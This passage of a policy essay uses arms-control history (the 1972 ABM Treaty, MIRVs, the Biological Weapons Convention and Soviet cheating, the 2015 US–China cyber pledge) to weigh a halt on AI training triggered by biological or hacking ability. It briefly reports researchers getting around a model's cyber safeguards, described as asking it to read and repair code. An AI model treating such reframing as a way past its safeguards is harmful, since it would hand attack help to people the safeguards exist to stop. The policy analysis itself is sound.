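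A missile defence would have weakened that expectation. It could not have stopped a full attack by a thousand missiles, but it might have stopped the few that survived a first strike. A country with a defence might therefore be tempted to strike first, and its rival would fear such an attack. The rival would probably respond by building more missiles, since an extra warhead cost less than the interceptors needed to stop it. Both countries would then have spent heavily without becoming safer. Scharre and Lamberth list missile defences among the weapons that states have tried to limit because such weapons could make a crisis more dangerous.

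Soviet leaders were at first reluctant to limit missile defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defences saved lives and that offensive missiles were the real problem. They became keener on a limit after the United States began building its own defence, probably because they expected the American system to be better.

The 1972 agreements required smaller sacrifices than they appear to. The United States had no plans for more missile silos, while the Soviet Union had been adding them quickly, so the freeze mostly restrained the Soviet side. The American missile defence that the ABM Treaty limited had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) uses the treaty to show that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over its rival at once.

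Both countries also kept far more missiles than they needed to destroy each other. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of retaliating, and that no such plateau is in sight for AI. If so, the 1972 agreements are a weaker precedent for halting AI development than they seem. The two countries capped a weapon they already had enough of, whereas a halt would require rivals to give up the next improvement in a technology whose value is still rising.

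### The warheads they left out

Neither agreement limited the number of warheads on a missile. In 1968 the United States had begun testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. It put them into service in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any.

That spring each government proposed a ban that the other was bound to refuse. The Americans offered to ban both testing and deployment, but insisted on inspectors inside the Soviet Union. A test ban would also have preserved the American lead, since the United States had already done its tests. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, without inspectors, but to allow testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither side seriously tried to compromise.

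Limits on MIRVs were hard to verify because satellites can count silos but not the warheads on each missile. However, flight tests are hard to hide from radar, and no military would rely on a system it had never tested, so a test ban could probably have worked without inspectors. The bigger obstacle was that the Pentagon wanted MIRVs, which could hit more targets with the same number of missiles and overwhelm a missile defence. The ABM Treaty largely removed the need to overwhelm defences, but the United States went on deploying MIRVs.

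The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and had them in service by 1975. Its missiles were bigger than America's, so they could carry more warheads. The largest, which NATO called the SS-18, held up to ten, while the American Minuteman III held three.

MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If each of its missiles carries one warhead, it must use two missiles to destroy one. If each carries ten, a single missile can destroy five, and if those five also carry MIRVs, the attacker eliminates many more warheads than it uses. By the late 1970s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of their land-based missiles with a fraction of its own.

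Henry Kissinger, who had directed the negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. William Hyland, a member of his staff, later called the failure to ban them a fateful decision that had damaged American security. A ban may not have been possible, since Moscow never offered to stop testing. But the United States had not seriously tried to find out, and its lead in MIRVs lasted only about five years.

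### Openness and its dangers

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare, even though arms races cost so much, because inspectors who check for cheating also see things that would help in a war. An agreement must therefore be transparent enough to reveal cheating without exposing so much that the other side is better off attacking or building up its own forces. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the rarity, they say, because a state could let inspectors in to prove that it is complying.

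They set this out in a model in which one state may arm and the other watches. Leaving aside a small discount for delayed rewards, the first state will keep to an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which a cheater would lose, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to get it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

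If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, the agreement holds when the chance of detection is at least one in three. If the weapon's value doubles, so that G is 100, the chance must be almost nine in ten. A more valuable weapon therefore requires closer monitoring. Inspectors can raise τ, but each increase may also reveal targets or weaknesses. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe.

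The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, rivals could always reach an agreement, even about a decisive weapon that one of them could build quickly. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. This assumes that the agreement has not weakened its ability to respond, as it would if the state had closed its laboratories and had to reopen them first.

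Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that concealed weapons work and protected him. Saddam had reason to fear the inspectors, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

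The same problem explains why the great powers of the 1920s limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them because they would have seen how far its military stocks had run down. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

Clever inspection methods can ease the problem. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. They gave up much more than they had in the 1972 freeze. Many of the missiles travelled on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the demand when its officials realised that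 Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American weapons plants.

The final treaty let each side keep inspectors at the gate of one missile plant. The Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages, so inspectors used an X-ray device to measure the second stage of each missile that left, without opening its container. Soviet leaders had decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would endanger the country. When the Politburo discussed inspections of troops in Europe in 1986, the head of the general staff warned that foreigners would see how disorganised the Soviet divisions were, but the politicians overruled him.

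The arms races in these three settings account for nearly 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is common. It is harder to say how much of that spending the problem caused. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze: it would have been left behind in numbers. By 1972 it had both satellites and rough parity, so comparing the two years cannot separate their effects. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, and a leader who wants an agreement may be more willing to conclude that inspections are safe.

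The MIRV decision fits the theory least well. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to secure it cheaply through an agreement, but the United States chose to pay for an arms race in which it expected to stay ahead. Other writers give more weight to political aims. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, thinks meaningful arms control is impossible when the United States wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to overturn it. That goes too far, because Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties in 1972 and 1987 while disagreeing about almost everything else.

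Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that in the 1920s nobody could reliably distinguish civilian vehicle production from preparation for war. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but would have deprived their economies of cars and lorries. A halt on large training runs would likewise be easy to check, because inspectors would not have to work out which models were military, but it would also deprive economies of the civilian benefits of new models.

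### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. He wanted defences against a small attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran. The treaty had rested on a balance between two superpowers and did nothing about a third country that might not be deterred. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. The next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have eliminated MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

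The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

That left New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It solved the counting problem of 1972 by letting inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years in 2021, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to new talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.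 The treaty expired in February 2026.

Any successor treaty has to account for China. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a 2022 American review projected that the United States would face two major nuclear rivals by 2030. China has refused to join talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Equal limits at American and Russian levels would let China build up its arsenal, while a freeze at current numbers would leave it with the smallest of the three.

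## Biological weapons: a ban on arms of doubtful military use

On April 10, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a complete ban on weapons that the United States had already given up. Six weeks later, they agreed to cap their nuclear missiles, which both countries valued highly, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect.

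### Why the United States gave them up

President Nixon announced on November 25, 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. No treaty required this, and he asked for nothing in return.

Commanders can hardly plan a battle around biological weapons, because their effects are slow and hard to predict. Infected soldiers can go on fighting for days before they fall ill, and wind and sunlight largely determine how many people breathe in a live dose. A contagious disease may also spread back to the attacker's own troops. Nixon described the consequences as "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". The weapons did have some military potential, since trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that agents sprayed from aircraft could reach people across a wide area.

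The United States also had a better deterrent. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that it would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

The low cost of germ weapons was another reason to abandon them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that a nuclear power had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a scale similar to that of nuclear weapons. The later Soviet programme supports his argument. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, found that virtually all Soviet lines of research followed ones already visible in the American programme. The Pentagon had also carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets, which the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied.

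### What the convention bans

After years of negotiations that always tied biological weapons to chemical ones, Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members may develop, produce or keep germs and toxins only in kinds and amounts that peaceful work, such as preventing disease, can justify. They also give up munitions for spreading germs and toxins. Whether work is legal therefore depends on its purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

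Leitenberg writes that the British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, and that the two superpowers removed both provisions. Other historians doubt that the draft included such inspections. Under the final text, a state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. The United States presumably accepted such weak enforcement because it thought the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating.

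### The Soviet expansion

Late in 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. Explanations of this decision are partly guesswork because the files remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies largely on interviews with scientists from the programme's civilian side, who had no access to the top-level decisions.

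Many Soviet officers shared the American view of germ weapons. By the late 1960s most senior figures in the defence ministry thought nuclear weapons far superior, and the germ programme was small and produced little. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov did the most to revive it. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers rejected the accepted laws of inheritance. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and according to Zilinskas he won it by persuading the leadership that genetic engineering would yield new weapons. He supposedly remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the germ programme and had been defending it against colleagues who saw no need for it.

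Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. The KGB told weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret, and Moscow claimed that the work had moved to universities and private companies. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion through a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army, who told Moscow after November 1969 that the United States still had a covert germ programme. A history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that this lie may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg later concluded that the lie did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the lie enlarged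 one part of a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway.

The new programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian institution. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for a major war with the United States. Together, they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them.

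It is less clear how the generals planned to use these weapons. The scientists whom Zilinskas interviewed could only guess, and many named China as the target because its population was so large. Zilinskas also suggests that germs could have disabled ports and airfields behind enemy lines, or killed Americans who had survived a nuclear war. But the Soviet sprayers and bomblets could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. In 1990 the stockpile still consisted of strains that nobody had genetically modified. The Americans were probably right that germs had little military value, but Soviet leaders did not share that view at the time.

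The treaty may even have made the weapons more attractive. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners valued the chance to surprise enemies who did not know about the new agents and so could not defend against them. Countries that trusted the convention had less reason to prepare. But because the arsenal was secret, it could not deter anyone.

Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control shows how little there was to hold Moscow back. Without inspectors, the chance of detecting unfinished work, τ, was close to zero. Their condition for keeping an agreement then reduces to

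S + k/λ ≥ G

For the agreement to hold, its value to the state (S) plus the cost of cheating (k) divided by the chance that cheating succeeds (λ) must at least equal the gain from the weapon (G). Even this condition is too optimistic for the Soviet case, because it assumes that a state loses S when its cheating succeeds. The Soviet Union kept the benefits of the agreement for as long as it kept its cheating secret.

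### How the programme came to light

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the convention gave other countries no right to inspect the site.

Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, also defected in 1992.

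American and British officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to shut down its germ programme. Mikhail Gorbachev had let inspectors into a missile plant under the INF Treaty, but he repeatedly denied that the germ programme existed. Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Opening the laboratories would have exposed a violation, and he was losing control of the country.

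Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officers who ran it in their jobs. That September Russia agreed to give Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. American and European aid helped convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work and gave outsiders access to them. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claims that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

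Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless count the modern ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms agreements, while acknowledging violators. That is reasonable for a treaty that nearly every country has joined, but in an agreement meant to restrain two rivals, one violator is half the membership. The United States was willing to sign because biological weapons had little value to it. Their low value also limited the harm when the United States turned out to have been wrong about Soviet compliance, but it did nothing to make the Soviet Union comply.

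### Biological uplift as a trigger

Nuclear threats might have deterred a Soviet germ attack, but they would not deter the small groups that would gain the most from AI help with biological weapons. A cult, for example, has no cities to lose, and its members may not care about surviving.

Governments also have reasons for caution that a small group may lack. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the Soviet germ warfare institute, caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. A Soviet attack on China would have carried a similar risk. Zilinskas notes that smallpox would have been a poor choice because it could have spread to neighbouring countries with low vaccination rates. Someone who wanted as many deaths as possible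 would see such spread as an advantage.

An epidemic that began in the United States or China would probably reach the other. Both countries therefore stand to lose if a small group learns to make pathogens from an AI model, whichever country developed the model. Neither gains an advantage over the other by letting its models teach novices to do this, so each has little of the incentive to cheat that creates a prisoner's dilemma.

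The argument is weaker for models that help trained scientists design new pathogens, because such models might add to a state's arsenal. Soviet generals had largely lost interest in biological weapons until Ovchinnikov told them about genetic engineering, and AI could revive a defence ministry's interest in the same way.

The same skills also serve medicine and biodefence. A model that can predict how a virus might evade a vaccine can help scientists make a better one. Governments would want such models in their biodefence laboratories and would probably ask for an exemption like the one in the 1972 convention. Inspectors would then have to judge what a laboratory wanted its model for, and Biopreparat shows how easily a state can hide a weapons programme behind civilian work.

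A still larger difficulty is that a halt would require governments to give up much more than the one minor weapons programme that Nixon ended. A halt agreement with a biological trigger would stop developers from training stronger general-purpose models, which would also stop progress in hacking, planning and everything else such models do. A government that has no use for biological uplift may still refuse the agreement because it wants those other capabilities.

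Governments are therefore likely to prefer narrower remedies. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that block sensitive questions about biology and hacking. Such safeguards are hard to maintain on open models, which users can download and modify, and almost all Chinese models are open. If a treaty allowed developers to avoid a halt by adding reliable safeguards, American companies could comply much more easily than Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as a hidden attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

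### What Washington and Beijing have said

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens, and called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. In September 2025 an official Chinese framework on AI safety gave a similar warning that terrorists and extremists could use AI to learn how to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Neither document proposed halting AI training.

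Each government's laboratories arouse suspicion. In an April 2025 report, the State Department said that China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research, according to The Washington Times (2025). The report also said that nobody had verified that China had dismantled an offensive programme it ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. China says that it complies with the convention and has never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

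At the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025, President Trump called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal would use AI to help check compliance with the existing ban and would not limit AI models themselves. Trump also blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the Covid pandemic, alluding to the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. The accusation makes biology an awkward subject for talks with China.

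The offer was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that visits would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treated the speech as a political opening for the treaty.

The administration did little with that opening in the following months. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by someone who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and that no published plan followed. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations under the convention, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. On verification, he said only that AI might "possibly support"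 eventual measures. Such software could sort through declarations and published research quickly, but it could not reveal what happens inside a laboratory that a government kept closed.

The formal negotiations have been slow too. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' meeting in December 2025, so it lasted one day instead of three. A working group has continued to discuss verification and six other subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the group had five negotiating days left after its August session to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Members had made progress on a body to review new science, but remained deeply divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology.

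The United States and China may find it easier to discuss the danger from small groups than to discuss each other's laboratories. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". China confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI. They have not announced that biological weapons will be a topic. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend including them, and want officials to exchange methods for testing models and reducing the risks without negotiating limits. Even that would require some trust, because sharing a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen also reveals what the testers think an attacker would need to know.

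## Cyber attack: the 2015 US–China pledge and the AI models of 2026

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets to benefit their own firms. Both governments kept the right to hack for national security, the use of hacking they valued most. In 2026, when AI models began finding software flaws by the thousand, officials in Washington and Beijing again had to decide how much of this ability to restrict.

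### A promise about trade secrets

The United States had been increasing pressure on China for two years. In May 2013 the Pentagon publicly accused China's military of hacking American firms, and a year later the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* quotes him calling the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" on September 16, nine days before the announcement.

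Each government pledged not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The pledge covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Conventus Law, 2015). The two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, to work on international norms and to hold regular high-level talks (Rennack and Theohary, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*). The agreement did not provide for inspectors or fixed penalties.

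The promise barred a Chinese officer from stealing an airliner's design for a Chinese manufacturer, but not from stealing the design of an American fighter for China's air force. The United States gave up very little, since Obama said at the announcement that it did not spy for commercial gain. It did spy for security, as Edward Snowden's leaks had shown in 2013, and a wider ban would have covered that spying too.

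### Chinese hacking after the pledge

The best public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016) by the security company FireEye, which counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served its interests. American networks accounted for 182 of them. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its word, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

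But the pledge cannot have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

The break-ins continued after the pledge, and FireEye found 13 groups active from late 2015 to mid-2016. In April and May 2016, three of them got into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye did not see the groups take any data. Another group seemed to be looking for information on American military projects, a kind of spying the pledge allowed. Others collected files on navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. FireEye acknowledged that it often could not tell commercial spying from security spying without knowing who used the data.

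Some Obama officials took the decline as proof that pressure had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks*. The Justice Department indicted the five officers in May 2014, so the timing fits that explanation, but it fits Xi's domestic plans just as well. He was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. American reports exposing Chinese hackers may have helped him do both, which is why Lawfare described the episode as closer to cooperation than coercion.

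The Council on Foreign Relations suggests instead that Beijing always meant to continue the break-ins and only wanted to stop getting caught. FireEye's numbers cannot rule this out, because they include only detected break-ins.

By November 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that China was well beyond the agreement's bounds, but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. The US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March 2018, in a passage quoted in FreightWaves' *USTR*. That office was defending a trade case against China and had reason to emphasize the worst evidence, so Joyce's account of a large but incomplete decline is more convincing.

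Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control suggests one reason why compliance might have weakened. In this model, a state keeps an agreement if it would lose enough by cheating. In 2015 China could hope to avoid sanctions by complying. By late 2018 the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods anyway, so China had less to gain by complying.

The pledge was at least partly verifiable, because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's network that a company like FireEye can investigate. A rival that trains an AI model to hack leaves no such traces until it uses the model. A halt triggered by hacking ability would therefore be harder to verify than the 2015 pledge.

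### Why hacking ability is hard to give up

Attackers often enter a computer through a flaw in its software. Someone who finds the flaw can report it so that it gets fixed, use it to read the owner's files, or use it to shut the system down. The search is the same in each case, so a government that gives up better tools for finding flaws loses some of its ability to spy, sabotage and defend itself.

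The United States and China routinely spy on each other through computer networks. They have also long accused each other of hacking critical infrastructure such as power grids, which a military might want to disable in a war. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that leaked documents appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing such attacks on neighbouring countries.

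Hacking would be a more difficult trigger than poison gas because of the need for defence. An army that gave up gas could still issue masks, but a government that stopped improving its flaw-finding models would leave flaws in its own networks that a cheating rival could find. The security dilemma would also remain. If an American agency finds a flaw in a browser used in both countries, it can have the flaw repaired or keep it secret and use it to spy on Chinese users, and it may be years before China learns which.

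Inspections would expose too much, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A state could not show inspectors its best hacking tools without disarming itself, because the tools rely on secret flaws that the other side could repair once it knew about them. Missiles, by contrast, still work after an inspector has counted them.

The Chinese security company 360 announced in June 2026 that it had built a flaw-finding system called Tulongfeng by combining existing AI models with human expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability, but said the combination matched the best American model, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The company said the system had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed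 105. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Zhou had a commercial interest in promoting the system. If he was even partly right, states could keep improving their hacking after a halt on training by building better tools around existing models, which would make a halt easier to accept but less effective.

### The agencies that wanted Claude Mythos

Zhou was referring to the American model Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that a preview version had found thousands of major flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 organisations so they could repair their systems first. This programme, Project Glasswing, later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think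 tank's request for access.

US agencies began asking for Mythos within days, although the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over contract terms. "Every agency except War [the Pentagon] wants to" use the company's models, an official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The official cited the Department of Energy, which feared a Chinese attack on the electricity grid. The Treasury, which is responsible for protecting the financial system, was also negotiating for access.

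The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos while the department's lawyers were arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through Britain's AI Security Institute.

CISA, the agency with the clearest defensive purpose, did not have access to Mythos in late April, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA helps power plants, banks and other essential services protect themselves against hackers. It had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration, but it is unclear whether that was why it lacked access.

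This does not prove that the government wanted Mythos for attack. Axios relied on anonymous sources who did not know how the NSA was using the model, and most other organisations were searching their own networks for flaws. But even a government that wants such a model only for defence still wants the next one, and a halt would deny it new models for both attack and defence.

Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through a contractor despite Anthropic's restrictions, according to a summary in the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

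### The June export order

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that told the national security agencies to design a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model was strong enough to need government review. The order gave this work to the security agencies instead of the civilian office that had tested frontier models until then. According to Lawfare, the loudest objection to an earlier draft was that it would slow American developers in the race with China, and the final version cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

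A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its version of Mythos with safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards to make the model give information about cyber attacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026).

The next evening, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and the stronger underlying model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

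David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly when he refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given no details of its security concern. The company understood that the supposed bypass consisted of asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that defenders made such requests every day.

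If Anthropic described the bypass correctly, the dispute shows how hard it would be to write a cyber trigger. The company thought the model was helping a programmer, while the government thought it was helping an attacker. An auditor under a halt agreement would have to settle similar disputes, and governments would have much more at stake than one company's product.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Two weeks later, however, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review, the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put the files containing a trained model under export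 control.

The US government accepted some losses on its own side. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). British hospitals and companies were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled, and several European politicians called for AI models of their own. Restricting access may therefore make more countries want to develop advanced AI, which would make a later halt harder to negotiate.

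The episode also left the United States with something close to a trigger for government review. An official told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to users vetted by officials, under pressure from the government. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

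Crossing this threshold leads to a review before release, but developers may continue training. China also could not use the threshold in its current form, because the test is classified. For both countries to use it as a trigger, Washington would have to show Beijing which hacking skills US agencies consider dangerous, and perhaps which ones they can already measure.

### How China reacted

Chinese officials and executives mostly treated Mythos as a capability that China needed to match. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou called it a "cyber nuclear weapon" that could not be left in American hands alone. He warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. He described flaw-finding AI as a national strategic asset, useful for both protecting infrastructure and gaining an advantage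 in attack. Zhou sits on the government's top political advisory body but does not speak for the government.

By August, Chinese officials were privately worried that the United States could use Mythos against them, and they resented being refused access to it, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find many flaws quickly, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and did not mention China's own hacking. Martin notes that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued a similar warning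 in June, saying it expected frontier models to change both attack and defence within months.

Both governments are therefore afraid, and fear is one of the conditions that might offset military value. But each mainly fears what the other could do with the capability. Fear of a rival's weapon can lead to an agreement, as it did with missile defence in 1972, when the two superpowers were roughly equal. In 2026 China was behind in hacking ability, and Zhou's response was that China "cannot afford to wait".

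### The shared threat from criminals

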